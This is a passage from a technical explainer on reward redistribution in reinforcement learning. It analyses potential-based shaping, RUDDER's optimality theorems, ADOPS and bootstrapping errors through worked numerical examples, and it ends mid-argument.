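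The bad potential slows learning even when it cancels. Suppose an agent bootstraps with a learning rate of 0.1 and initial estimates of 0, and action C always leads to W. The agent receives the 50 immediately but learns about the later −50 only gradually. Its estimate for C rises to about 19 by the tenth try, well above the true value of A, and does not fall below 10 until the twenty-fifth. The theorem applies to the values the agent eventually learns, so it does not rule out this temporary overestimate.

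### RUDDER's constant

If the terms for the start and end do not cancel, Arjona-Medina and colleagues subtract from every potential the quantity

$$c = \frac{\Phi(s_0,a_0) - \gamma^T\Phi(s_T,a_T)}{1-\gamma^T},$$

where the potential may also depend on the action. This adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to each shaping reward. Over $T$ steps the discounted additions come to $(1-\gamma^T)c$, which is exactly what the sum needs to become 0.

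The value of $c$ depends on how the episode starts and ends and on how long it lasts, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues call it a constant. Take an episode with two shaping rewards, a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting potential of 0. If the final potential is 10, then $c$ is about −42.6 and each shaping reward falls by about 4.26. If the final potential is 0, the shaping rewards stay as they are. The reward for the first step therefore depends on how the episode ends, and a program can compute it only afterwards. Every episode keeps its discounted total, so the invariance proof still applies. However, they describe the new process as an MDP, which is generally true only if $c$ is the same in every episode.

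The formula also breaks down at $\gamma = 1$, the setting RUDDER uses, because it divides by zero. No other constant would help, since subtracting the same number from two potentials leaves their difference unchanged. Their alternative, which does work, is to add one state before the start and one after the end, both with potential 0. The step into the original starting state then adds that state's potential to the reward, and the step into the new end state subtracts the potential of the original final state.

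### The converse

The telescoping sum shows that shaping with zero potential at both ends preserves every episode's return. Skalse and colleagues prove a converse for finite MDPs with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 and rewards that depend on the state, the action and the next state. If two reward functions give the same return for every possible trajectory from a starting state, they differ only by potential-based shaping with a potential of 0 in all starting states, and by arbitrary changes to transitions that the agent can never reach.

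In the proof, they take a state $s$ that the agent can reach in $n$ steps, and compare the two returns from $s$ onward. Write $G(\zeta)$ and $\tilde G(\zeta)$ for the new and original returns of the opening $\zeta$ that leads to $s$, and $G(\xi)$ and $\tilde G(\xi)$ for the returns of a continuation $\xi$. Because the two complete returns are equal,

$$\tilde G(\xi) - G(\xi) = \frac{G(\zeta) - \tilde G(\zeta)}{\gamma^n}.$$

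The left side does not depend on how the agent reached $s$, and the right side does not depend on what it does next, so both equal a number that depends only on $s$, which is the potential $\Phi(s)$. Splitting off the first step of the continuation gives $R = \tilde R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The same argument works at $\gamma = 1$ if all episodes end.

The scheme that gives half of the final reward early must therefore be a form of shaping, and its potential is 5 in X and M and 0 in W. If someone claims that a new reward function of this kind preserves all returns, we can ask them for its potential.

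The same paper defines S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states of a single action, rather than across time, while keeping the expected immediate reward the same. For example, action B could earn 1 for landing in M and −9 for landing in W. The average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the value of B is still 9, but the two possible episodes now return 11 and −9 instead of 10 and 0. The new task is return-equivalent to the original but not strictly return-equivalent.

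This kind of equivalence depends on the transition probabilities. If B leads to M only half the time, its value is 5 under the original rewards but 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1 under the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large wherever the transition probabilities change, which is a concern when an agent trains in a simulator and then acts in the real world. A redistribution that preserves each episode's return avoids this problem because the returns are equal whatever the probabilities are.

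### A potential over histories

Many redistributions use rewards that depend on more of the past than the current transition, so the converse does not cover them. A bookkeeping argument extends it. Let $h_k$ be the history of the episode after $k$ steps, and define its potential as the redistributed reward so far minus the original reward so far:

$$\Phi(h_k) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} R_t - \sum_{t=1}^{k}\tilde R_t.$$

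The next step changes this difference by $R_{k+1} - \tilde R_{k+1}$, so

$$R_{k+1} = \tilde R_{k+1} + \Phi(h_{k+1}) - \Phi(h_k).$$

This is potential-based shaping without a discount. The potential is 0 at the start, when the agent has received no reward, and 0 at the end, because the totals are equal. If the rewards are noisy, the same argument works with their expected values given the states and actions. With a discount, the potential is the discounted difference so far divided by $\gamma^k$, as in the proof by Skalse and colleagues.

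Every causal redistribution that preserves the total reward is therefore potential-based shaping, with a potential that depends on the history. Without causality, the reward so far could depend on later events, and the history alone would not determine the potential. The history only has to include whatever the rewards so far depend on. Under RUDDER's definition of causality, a reward cannot depend on anything after the agent's latest action, while shaping rewards also depend on the next state, but the argument works for both.

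Ordinary shaping is the case in which all histories that end in the same state have the same potential. Consider a scheme that gives a reward of 9 as soon as the agent picks B, or 1 as soon as it picks C, and gives the rest of the return at the last step. Both episodes must return 10, so the last step from state M gives 1 after B and 9 after C. The potential in M is therefore 9 or 1, depending on the earlier action, so the scheme is not ordinary shaping. For an agent that remembers the earlier action, it is ordinary shaping with a larger state that includes that action.

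One task in the experiments Klassen describes requires enlarging the state. The agent must collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the state records which flags it already has. The potential can then rise with each flag, even on a square the agent has visited before.

*RUDDER* argues that shaping can still be exponentially slow when rewards are delayed, because it keeps the original reward. That is a risk with a poor potential, but keeping the original reward is not itself the problem. By the bookkeeping argument, if the potential in X is 10, the last step there gives the original 10 plus a shaping reward of −10, so no delayed reward remains. Using the optimal value of each state as its potential removes the expected future reward in this way throughout the task.

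A program can log the cumulative difference between the new and original rewards during each episode. If this difference is not 0 at the end of an episode, the redistribution has changed that episode's total reward by that amount.

### Potentials that depend on actions or time

A designer may want to mark an action as promising, which a potential over states cannot do. In 2003 Eric Wiewiora and colleagues therefore extended the potential to pairs of a state and an action. In their look-ahead advice, the shaping reward is

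$$F_t = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t,a_t).$$

Suppose the potential is 5 for choosing A at the start and 0 for everything else, with no discount. After A, the first step gives a reward of 0 − 5 = −5, so the learned value of A is 5 instead of 10, while B stays at 9. A now looks worse than B, even though the potential was meant to favour A. The agent has to add the potential back when it compares actions, which restores A's value to 10.

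Adding a state before the start would restore the episode's total, because the step from that state would give the 5. But the agent would receive the 5 before taking action A, so an algorithm that counts only the rewards after an action would still get the comparison wrong. Arjona-Medina and colleagues classify look-ahead advice as non-causal because the reward for one step depends on the next action.

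Look-back advice uses the current and previous pairs instead:

$$F_t = \Phi(s_t,a_t) - \gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

Now A gets a reward of 5 at the first step and 10 − 5 = 5 at the last. The values of the three actions are again 10, 9 and 1, and the agent can compare them directly. The drawback is that the reward becomes second-order Markov, meaning it depends on both the current and the previous state-action pair.

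The potential can also change over time. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that optimal policies stay the same if the shaping reward is $\gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$, where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent arrives in the two states. The sum still telescopes as long as the program subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state that it added when the agent arrived. If the potential comes from a neural network and an update changes its output from 10 to 12 while the agent is in the state, subtracting the new value on departure makes the total 2 too low.

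With these extensions, it seemed possible to convert any advice into a form that could be used without changing the optimal policy. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning an arbitrary bonus into a potential over states, actions and time. However, Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

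The algebra of look-ahead advice shows why such a conversion is difficult. To reproduce a given bonus on average, the potential of a state-action pair must equal the negative of the expected sum of bonuses from that pair onward. For the bonus of 2 in M, this gives potentials of 0 for A, −1.8 for B and −0.2 for C. Subtracting them from the original values gives 10, 10.8 and 1.2. The plain bonus produced the same values, so the conversion leaves its effect unchanged, with B still highest. If the agent adds the potentials back, the values return to 10, 9 and 1, which no longer reflect the advice.

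### Paying a bonus back

Another approach gives the agent its bonus and later takes it back. Forbes and colleagues developed it for intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for exploring. One well-known intrinsic motivation method, random network distillation (RND), gives larger bonuses for unfamiliar observations. Such bonuses depend on the whole training history and can distract the agent from the task. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, RND agents tend to seek out danger for its own sake.

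Generalized reward matching subtracts each bonus once, either all at once or in parts, at the same step or later. With a delay of $D$ steps, the shaping reward away from the ends of the episode is

$$F'_t = F_t - \gamma^{-D}F_{t-D},$$

and the last step settles all bonuses that are still outstanding. The discounted bonuses and repayments then add up to 0 in every episode, so the method is an exact redistribution of the original return. Its history potential is the sum of bonuses that the agent has not yet paid back, adjusted for the discount. The bonus itself must not depend on the agent's future actions.

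The factor $\gamma^{-D}$ becomes a problem when the delay is long. Potential-based intrinsic motivation, an earlier method by the same group, subtracts all the bonuses at the last step. Forbes and colleagues tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an episode can last 4,500 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99 for the bonuses. In the longest episodes, a bonus from the start is therefore subtracted at more than $10^{19}$ times its original size. The agent soon stood still in every situation and never earned any of the game's own reward. In the tasks where the method had worked, episodes lasted at most 640 steps, which limits the factor to about 620.

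Of the delays tested, shorter ones worked better, and one step worked best. But over ten runs each, two versions with this delay still scored significantly lower than RND with no correction. The optimal policies were the same as in the game, but the agent was worse at finding good ones.

### Preserving optimal policies without equal returns

To preserve the best policy, a bonus does not have to cancel. Forbes and colleagues give the simplest counterexample: a bonus equal to the original reward doubles every return and leaves the best policy in place, but it is not a difference of potentials. Skalse and colleagues characterize exactly which changes preserve the set of optimal policies in a given MDP. There must be a function $\Psi$ of the state such that

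$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. The function $\Psi$ is the optimal value under the new rewards. The values of the other actions can change freely as long as they stay below it. Using this freedom requires knowing which actions are optimal, while ordinary shaping requires no such knowledge.

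Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), the method that Forbes and colleagues propose, estimates what it needs to know during training. It leaves a bonus alone unless the bonus would change which actions are best. In its ideal form, let $V_E$ and $Q_E$ be the optimal values of the state and the action under the original reward, and $V_I$ the highest expected sum of bonuses for a policy that is optimal in the original task. If an action is worse than the best one, ADOPS adds the correction

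$$F_2 = \min\bigl(0,\; V_E - Q_E + V_I(s) - \gamma V_I(s') - F - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

to the bonus $F$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. This cuts the bonus just enough to keep the action below the best one. For an action that is already the best, a similar formula without $\varepsilon$ can only raise the bonus.

In the earlier example with a bonus of 2 for M and no discount, action A never reaches M, so $V_I$ is 0 at the start. Action B is worth 1 less than A, so after B the correction for landing in M is $1 - 2 - \varepsilon$, which reduces the bonus to just under 1. Action C is worth 9 less than A, so its bonus stays at 2. The action values are now 10 for A, just under 9.9 for B and 1.2 for C. A is still the best action, although an episode through B and M returns about 11 and one through C and M returns 12.

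However, the gaps between policies are no longer reliable. If the bonus is 20 for landing in either M or W, the correction cuts it to just under 1 after B and just under 9 after C, so both actions have a value of $10 - \varepsilon$. Forbes and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to one ten-millionth in their experiments. With these numbers, an agent that falls short of the optimum by $\varepsilon$ under the new rewards could be picking C every time, and earning 1 per episode instead of 10 under the original rewards. This cannot happen under strict return-equivalence, which preserves the gaps.

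The ideal form also needs the optimal values, which are known only after the task is solved. The practical version instead uses the values of the agent's current policy, as estimated by its neural networks. The proof for this version assumes that the estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would make it clearly better. Neither assumption is easy to verify, but logged episodes are enough to check whether a redistribution preserves each episode's total reward.

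Forbes and colleagues tested three versions of ADOPS on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with 20 runs each. All three scored higher on average than RND and significantly higher than the earlier methods that preserve optimal policies. One of those earlier methods, from Behboudian and colleagues, shrinks the bonus to zero during training, and its scores fell rapidly as the bonus ran out. Only the ADOPS version that phases in its correction during training was significantly better than RND ($p = 0.038$). It starts with no correction, so the agent explores early on with a bonus that can still change the optimal policy.

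## Deciding where in the episode the reward should go

There are infinitely many ways to redistribute a reward without changing any episode's total. In the three-action example, a scheme could take 100 from the agent at the first step and give it back at the end. The optimal policies stay the same, but the agent now has a larger delayed reward to learn about. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore evaluate a redistribution by how much reward the agent can still expect after each action. If that expected reward is zero, the immediate reward is enough to judge the action.

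### The expected future reward

They write $\kappa$ for the expected sum of the rewards that follow the immediate one. If $R_{t+1}$ is the immediate reward for step $t$ and $T$ is the last step, then

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+2} + \dots + R_{T+1} \mid s_t, a_t].$$

The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus $\kappa_t$. A redistribution is called optimal if $\kappa_t = 0$ at every step before the last. An agent can then learn the value of an action by averaging its immediate rewards, without bootstrapping or waiting for the episode to end.

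Under the original rewards of the example, $\kappa$ is 10 after A, 9 after B and 1 after C. Moving half of the final reward to the landing step lowers these values to 5, 4.5 and 0.5. Subtracting 100 first and adding it back later raises them to 110, 109 and 101.

When $\kappa$ is zero, later rewards can still be positive or negative, as long as they average to zero.

### Rewards as changes in the action value

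RUDDER's Theorem 2 identifies the rewards that achieve this. It assumes that the original task gives its whole reward at the end, and that the new reward is second-order Markov. Write $h_t$ for the expected new reward at step $t$, given the current and the previous state-action pair, and $\tilde Q_t$ for the current pair's action value in the original task. Then $\kappa$ is zero at every step exactly when

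$$h_t = \tilde Q_t - \tilde Q_{t-1}.$$

The first step has no predecessor, so its expected reward is simply $\tilde Q_0$.

To prove the first direction, suppose that $\kappa$ is zero everywhere and take any opening of an episode up to step $t$. The original and the new rewards have the same expected total given this opening. Under the original rewards, everything is still to come, so the expected total is $\tilde Q_t$. Under the new rewards, it is the sum of the expected rewards up to step $t$, plus the expected future reward. Since each new reward depends only on two neighbouring pairs, nothing before step $t$ affects the rewards still to come, and their expected sum is $\kappa_t = 0$. Therefore

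$$\tilde Q_t = h_0 + h_1 + \dots + h_t.$$

Subtracting the same equation for step $t-1$ leaves only the reward for step $t$ on the right, which gives the formula.

Conversely, suppose the rewards are differences between action values. The future rewards then telescope to $\tilde Q_T - \tilde Q_t$. No original reward arrives before the end, so the expected value of $\tilde Q_T$ at step $t$ is $\tilde Q_t$, and the expected difference is zero. The same argument works for any stretch of the future, so each later reward individually has an expected value of zero.

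In the example, the first rewards are the action values 10, 9 and 1. The second reward is the value of the last step (10 in X and M, 0 in W) minus the value of the first action.

| Episode | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 |
| B, then M | 9 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 |
| B, then W | 9 | 0 − 9 = −9 | 0 |
| C, then M | 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 |
| C, then W | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

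Every total matches the original. The expected second reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 after B and 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 after C. The agent now sees the true value of B on its first try, whereas with the original rewards it needed about 36 tries to estimate that value well enough. In the watch repairer's terms, the 9 is the average booked in advance, and the 1 or −9 is the adjustment made once the outcome is known.

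If a task ends in success (a return of 1) or failure (0), the action value is the probability of success, and the optimal redistribution gives each step a reward equal to the change in that probability. A step that raises the chance of success from 20 to 60 percent gets a reward of 0.4, and the reward is −0.4 if a later step lowers it back to 20 percent.

Some tasks also give rewards along the way. The theorem then applies after moving those rewards to the end and adding the running total to the state. The running total is part of the action value in the delayed task, so when we write the formula with the action values of the task as it was before the move, it becomes

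$$\tilde R_t + \tilde Q_t - \tilde Q_{t-1},$$

where $\tilde R_t$ is the original reward for the previous step. This is the error term from the temporal-difference update, calculated with the correct action values instead of estimates.

Patil and colleagues extend the second direction of the theorem to rewards that depend on a longer past, but the first direction then needs an extra condition. For example, the expected future reward could be 1 after one history and −1 after another. If both histories are equally likely and end in the same state-action pair, $\kappa$ is zero for that pair even though the rewards are not differences between action values.

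Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose correcting an imperfect redistribution by estimating $\kappa$ and adding $\kappa_t - \kappa_{t-1}$ to each reward, with $\kappa$ set to 0 before the start and after the end of the episode. These additions sum to zero over the episode. In the example, the correction adds 10, 9 or 1 to the original reward at the first step and subtracts the same amount at the last, which produces the rewards in the table. The correction has the same form as look-back advice, with $\kappa$ as the potential.

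### Recovering the action values

After the first step, the immediate reward is no longer the original action value, because the formula subtracts the value of the previous pair. Theorem 3 shows that this does not affect comparisons between actions. Under an optimal redistribution,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) = \tilde Q^\pi(s,a) - \psi^\pi(s),$$

where $\psi^\pi(s)$ is the average original value of the pair that came before state $s$. This average could in principle differ between actions in the same state. It does not, because a Markov policy picks its action by looking only at the state. Once we know the state, the action gives no further information about how the agent got there.

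Suppose the agent picks A, B and C equally often. Nine out of ten visits to M then follow B and one follows C, so $\psi(M)$ is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, and the average reward in M is 10 − 8.2 = 1.8. If M also had an action worth 7 that the policy almost never picks, the average reward for that action would be 7 − 8.2 = −1.2, and the gap between the two actions would still be 3.

The advantage of an action is its value minus the policy's average value in that state. Since $\psi$ lowers both by the same amount, the advantages are the same as in the original task. Algorithms that only need advantages or the ranking of actions can therefore use the redistributed reward directly. (The proof in the appendix has a plus sign in front of $\psi$ in the relation between the state values. It should be a minus, but $\psi$ cancels either way.)

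The theorem also covers data from a different policy, as long as that policy is Markov. The policy changes the mix of previous pairs and therefore the offset, but the offset still depends only on the state. This can fail if the policy has memory. Suppose M has two equally good buttons, and an agent presses the left one after B and the right one after C. The left button then earns 1 on average and the right one 9. An agent with memory should therefore only compare actions that follow the same history.

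The redistribution is also optimal only for the policy whose action values it uses. Suppose M has a button worth 10 and a button worth 0, and the agent presses them equally often. Action B is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is less than a safe action worth 6. Once the agent learns to press only the button worth 10, B is worth 9. A redistribution based on the old policy still gives only 4.5 at the first step, so $\kappa$ after B rises from 0 to 4.5. All episode totals are still correct, so the optimal policies have not changed. But an agent that chooses actions only by their immediate rewards will keep choosing the safe action until someone updates the redistribution.

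### Whether the new reward can be Markov

The second reward in M is 1 after B and 9 after C, so the state no longer determines the expected reward. The Bellman equation therefore fails, and an algorithm that bootstraps can rank the actions wrongly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues claim in Theorem A3 that this dependence on the past is unavoidable in general, because an optimal redistribution cannot be Markov.

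Their proof collects the expected rewards at each step into a vector $r_{t+1}$ with one entry per state-action pair. A matrix $P$ contains the probabilities of going from each pair at step $t$ to each pair at step $t+1$. An expected future reward of zero requires $P\,r_{t+1} = 0$. They choose a task in which $P$ has full rank and at least as many rows as columns, so the only solution is $r_{t+1} = 0$. If this holds at every later step, all the reward must arrive at the first step, which they argue is impossible.

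The three-action example shows when the claim is true. Its matrix, with rows for A, B and C and columns for X, M and W, is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has full rank, so a Markov reward for the last step must average 0 in each of the three states. Suppose the first reward depends only on the first action. Then an episode through B has the same expected return whether it lands in M or W. But the original returns are 10 for M and 0 for W, so no redistribution can satisfy all of these conditions.

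The conclusion changes if the reward may also depend on the next state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, consider potential-based shaping with the policy's own value function $\tilde V^\pi$ as the potential. Without a discount, the new reward is

$$R = \tilde R + \tilde V^\pi(s') - \tilde V^\pi(s).$$

Shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential, so the new value of every state is $\tilde V^\pi(s) - \tilde V^\pi(s) = 0$. Whichever action the agent takes, the expected return from the next state onward is therefore 0. We can also keep each episode's total reward the same by setting the potential of the starting state to 0, which changes only the first reward.

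In the example, this is the scheme that gives the whole reward on landing. Every episode's total reward is unchanged, $\kappa$ is zero after all three actions, and the Bellman equation holds. The new process is also an MDP under RUDDER's definition, which allows the reward and the next state to depend on each other. The proof of Theorem A3 doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every policy has the same expected return if all reward arrives at the first step. But the first reward can depend on the first action, and here its average is 10, 9 or 1, depending on the action.

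If redistribution must preserve each policy's expected return but not the return of each episode, a Markov reward can also depend on only the current state and action. In the example, the task could give a reward of 10, 9 or 1 for the first action and nothing later. More generally, averaging the shaped reward over the possible next states gives the action's advantage, which is zero on average under the policy itself. The full-rank assumption rules out this solution. When a state has two available actions, their columns in $P$ are proportional because the agent reaches the state with the same probabilities in both cases. $P$ then cannot have full column rank, so the assumption holds only for steps at which the agent has no choice.

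Theorem A3 is therefore correct for redistributions that preserve every episode's total and whose reward depends only on the current state and action. It does not show that an MDP must have delayed rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a remark after Corollary A1, where they cite Schulman and colleagues for the related approach of shaping with the exact value function. The remark is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that shaping methods are not optimal because they keep the original reward.

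Using the differences between action values has one advantage over shaping with the value function. Shaping leaves the noise of the next transition in an action's reward. The first reward after B is still 10 or 0, so its variance is still 9 and the agent still needs about 36 tries. With the differences, the first reward is always 9, and where the agent happens to land affects only the second reward. The drawback is that the reward in M now varies with the earlier action, so rewards still contain noise from the past.

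Both calculations assume exact values, but an agent that had them would already know how good its actions are. In generalized advantage estimation (GAE), Schulman and colleagues instead use an estimated value function and sum the shaped rewards with an extra discount factor $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, errors in the estimated values do not bias the result, but the variance is high. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the variance but introduces bias if the estimate is wrong. The PPO baseline in RUDDER's Atari experiments already used GAE.

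They also define a response function that makes the effect of a redistribution easy to see:

$$\chi(l; s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t,a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t].$$

An action's response measures how much the action changes the expected reward $l$ steps later. If the agent picks A, B and C equally often, its average return is about 6.67. Under the original rewards, action B therefore has a response of 9 − 6.67 = 2.33 one step later and none immediately. Under either of the two optimal schemes, the whole 2.33 comes immediately.

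### Finding the steps without the action values

A practical method has to find a good redistribution before the action values are known. RUDDER relies on changes in the return predicted by a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, whose memory cells carry information from step to step.

This works best when the expected return changes at only a few steps. *Blog post to RUDDER* gives the example of an agent that needs a key to open the door to a treasure room. Picking up the key and opening the door each raise the expected return, which stays constant in between. Learning the largest jumps reduces the prediction error the most, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues expect the network to learn them first. Even a rough redistribution can then help, because it rewards the actions that matter most.

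Taking differences also removes some errors. If the network overestimates the return by 2 at two consecutive steps, the reward between them is still correct. But if it overestimates by 2 at one step and by nothing at the next, the reward is 2 too low. A network without memory has to work out the expected return again from every new image, which makes such fluctuations more likely. An LSTM can leave its memory unchanged when nothing relevant happens.

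However, the network's prediction may not depend on the important action. If the final state shows that the agent has the key, the network can predict the return from that state alone, and the step at which the agent picked up the key gets no reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away and address it by feeding the network the differences between consecutive states. The key then appears in the input only when the agent picks it up, so the network has to store that event to predict the return.

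They also considered integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that trace a finished prediction back to the inputs that contributed to it. Both methods use later parts of the episode to assign reward to earlier steps, so the reward for an action can depend on what happens afterwards. They prefer to use differences between predictions because this dependence adds variance.

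Patil and colleagues tested directly whether RUDDER's LSTM finds the important steps in an episode. In their one-dimensional task, an agent must collect a key and then open a chest. They trained the LSTM on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and counted an important step as detected if its reward was above the episode's average. Over 1,000 test episodes and ten trials, the average detection rate was 0.46 for the LSTM and 0.96 for their own method, which aligns successful demonstrations. The result shows that the LSTM needs more data than this, but the evaluation of reward redistribution is not independent, because three of the researchers also worked on RUDDER.

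### Speed on tasks built to be hard

The experiments in *RUDDER* (2019) mostly measure how quickly agents learn. The paper uses one artificial task, Trace-Back, to compare its method with potential-based shaping. The agent starts in the middle of a 15-by-15 grid and makes 20 moves. If it first goes up and then right, it loses 50 at the second move and gains 150 at the end, for a return of 100. Any other opening earns 50 at the second move and nothing later. The agent moves at random after the second move, so only its first two decisions matter, and the immediate reward favors the openings with the lower return.

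Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested ordinary shaping, look-ahead advice and look-back advice, each with three potentials from RUDDER's network: the redistributed reward, the expected sum of future redistributed rewards, and the predicted return. For the shorter delays, they used a smaller grid and shorter episodes. The table shows the average number of episodes until the agent reached 90 percent of the maximum return, using the best potential for each shaping method. The baseline is Q-learning, a bootstrapping algorithm that assumes the agent will take the next action with the highest estimated value.

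| Method | Delay of 6 | Delay of 10 | Delay of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER (two versions) | 727–996 | 906–1,186 | 1,049–1,159 |
| Look-back advice | 4,036 | 10,982 | 35,852 |
| Ordinary shaping | 11,397 | 37,033 | 170,455 |
| Look-ahead advice | 12,623 | 43,089 | 181,974 |
| Q-learning with eligibility traces | 14,720 | 44,017 | 186,874 |

RUDDER was much faster, and its learning time hardly grew with the delay, but these numbers don't show that it is exponentially faster. Q-learning's learning time grew roughly quadratically, by a factor of about 4.5 when the delay doubled from 6 to 12 and about 4.2 when it doubled from 10 to 20. If the growth were exponential, the second factor would have been much larger than the first.

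The result also does not show that shaping is inherently slower. If the potential had equaled the exact state values, ordinary shaping would have left no delayed reward in Trace-Back either, but the learned potentials were probably far from exact. In another task, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER solved the problem while the network's early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as a value function.

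The RUDDER paper leaves Monte Carlo estimation out of the Trace-Back comparison, although its appendix notes that Monte Carlo solves the task very fast. Nothing after the second move affects the return, so averaging whole returns works well. A second task, The Choice, is meant to be hard for Monte Carlo estimation. Only the first action affects the expected return, but later random events add a lot of noise to the return. With a delay of 10, RUDDER needed about 3,500 episodes on average and Monte Carlo estimation about 10,900. With a delay of 35, RUDDER needed about 3,900 and Monte Carlo estimation about 50,500. RUDDER has a clear advantage on this type of problem, which is the type the watch repairer faces, but again the gap grows far more slowly than exponentially.

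### Scores on Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues then added RUDDER to PPO and compared it with PPO alone on 52 Atari games, with three random seeds per game. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games, as measured by average score during training, and had the higher final score on 29. If each game were a fair coin toss, RUDDER would win at least 32 games about 6 percent of the time and at least 29 about 24 percent. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence of a general improvement.

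The differences on individual games were often large. Arjona-Medina and colleagues identified four games in which high scores depend on delayed rewards and less on extensive exploration. RUDDER raised the final score from 56 to 192 in *Bowling*, from 616 to 1,827 in *Solaris*, from 820 to 1,350 in *Venture* and from 1,616 to 4,770 in *Seaquest*, where it rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen. But the final score fell from 32,383 to 15,068 in *Hero*, where the network rewarded irrelevant events, and from 28,763 to 16,631 in *Qbert*, where it overfitted to the first levels. Neither method scored any points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, since there is nothing to redistribute until the agent finds a reward.

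These scores do not show whether the redistribution preserved the optimal policies. A lower score in *Hero* could mean that the new rewards favour a different policy, or only that they made the best policy harder to find. A higher score in *Bowling* does not settle the question either, because an agent can improve a great deal even if the optimal policy under the new rewards differs slightly from the game's. Trace-Back is a little more informative, because the optimal return is known and the agent came close to it, but it is a single task with one correct opening.

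The Atari version also departs from the theorem's assumptions. To save computing time, Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained the network on chunks of 512 steps and used PPO's value estimate for the reward after each chunk. They also mixed the advantages from the original and redistributed rewards, giving the redistributed ones more weight when the network's predictions were more accurate. The invariance proof requires each episode's total reward to stay exactly the same, which this procedure doesn't guarantee. Testing for invariance would require comparing the original and redistributed totals of complete games, or using a task small enough to calculate the optimal policies under both sets of rewards.

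## Choosing a learning algorithm when rewards depend on the past or the future

The invariance theorem covers the expected returns of policies, not how a learning algorithm estimates them. Many algorithms estimate returns in ways that work only for certain kinds of reward. If a redistribution makes rewards depend on earlier actions, bootstrapping can rank actions wrongly, and an algorithm that counts only the rewards after each action can fail when rewards depend on later actions. In both cases every episode keeps its total reward, so the best policy is unchanged, but the agent may not find it.

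### Bootstrapping on rewards that depend on the past

In the three-action example, the scheme based on differences between action values gives a reward of 10, 9 or 1 for the first action and corrects the total at the last step. After B, the correction is 1 in M and −9 in W. After C, it is 9 in M and −1 in W.

Suppose an agent picks the three actions equally often and learns one value per state. Nine in ten visits to M follow B, so its estimate for M settles at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Nine in ten visits to W follow C, so the estimate for W settles at 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.8. The estimate for X is 0. One-step bootstrapping then adds the expected estimate for the next state to the first reward:

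| First action | First reward + expected next estimate | Result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 + 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × (−1.8) | 10.44 | 9 |
| C | 1 + 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1.8) | −0.44 | 1 |

Action B has a higher estimated value than A, so an agent that acts on these estimates earns 9 per episode instead of 10. More data of the same kind does not help, because the estimates have already converged. An agent that averages whole returns estimates the values as 10, 9 and 1, as it would with the original rewards.

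The error depends on how often the data contain B and C:

| Share of B among tries of B and C | Estimate for M | Estimate for W | Bootstrapped value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.00 | −1.10 | 13.39 |
| 50% | 1.80 | −1.80 | 10.44 |
| 90% | 1.10 | −5.00 | 9.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −9.00 | 9.00 |

The value of A is 10 in every row, so B looks better than A whenever B's share is below about 68 percent. This can keep an agent from settling on A or B. Once it switches to B, B's share rises and its estimated value falls below 10. The agent then returns to A and explores B and C equally often, which raises the estimate for B back to 10.44.

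When rewards are Markov, Q-learning avoids this dependence on the data. It converges to the optimal action values whichever policy the agent follows, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. That guarantee does not apply here because the rewards are not Markov. The agent has no choice in M and W, so Q-learning makes the same updates as above and also arrives at 10.44.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

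Write $G'$ for the sum of all rewards after the immediate one. Whatever the rewards depend on, we can average over the next state and action first:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[G' \mid s,a,s',a'] \,\big|\, s,a\,\bigr].$$

The Bellman equation replaces the inner expectation with $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G' \mid s',a']$, which doesn't condition on the previous state and action. The two expectations are equal when rewards are Markov. In the example, the equation uses 1.8, the average reward over all visits to M, instead of the reward of 1 that always follows B and M.

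The history potential shows how large the error is for any causal redistribution of a Markov task. Recall that $\Phi(h)$ is the new reward so far minus the original reward so far. The expected total after a given history and action is the same in both processes, so any reward that the new scheme has paid early must be missing later:

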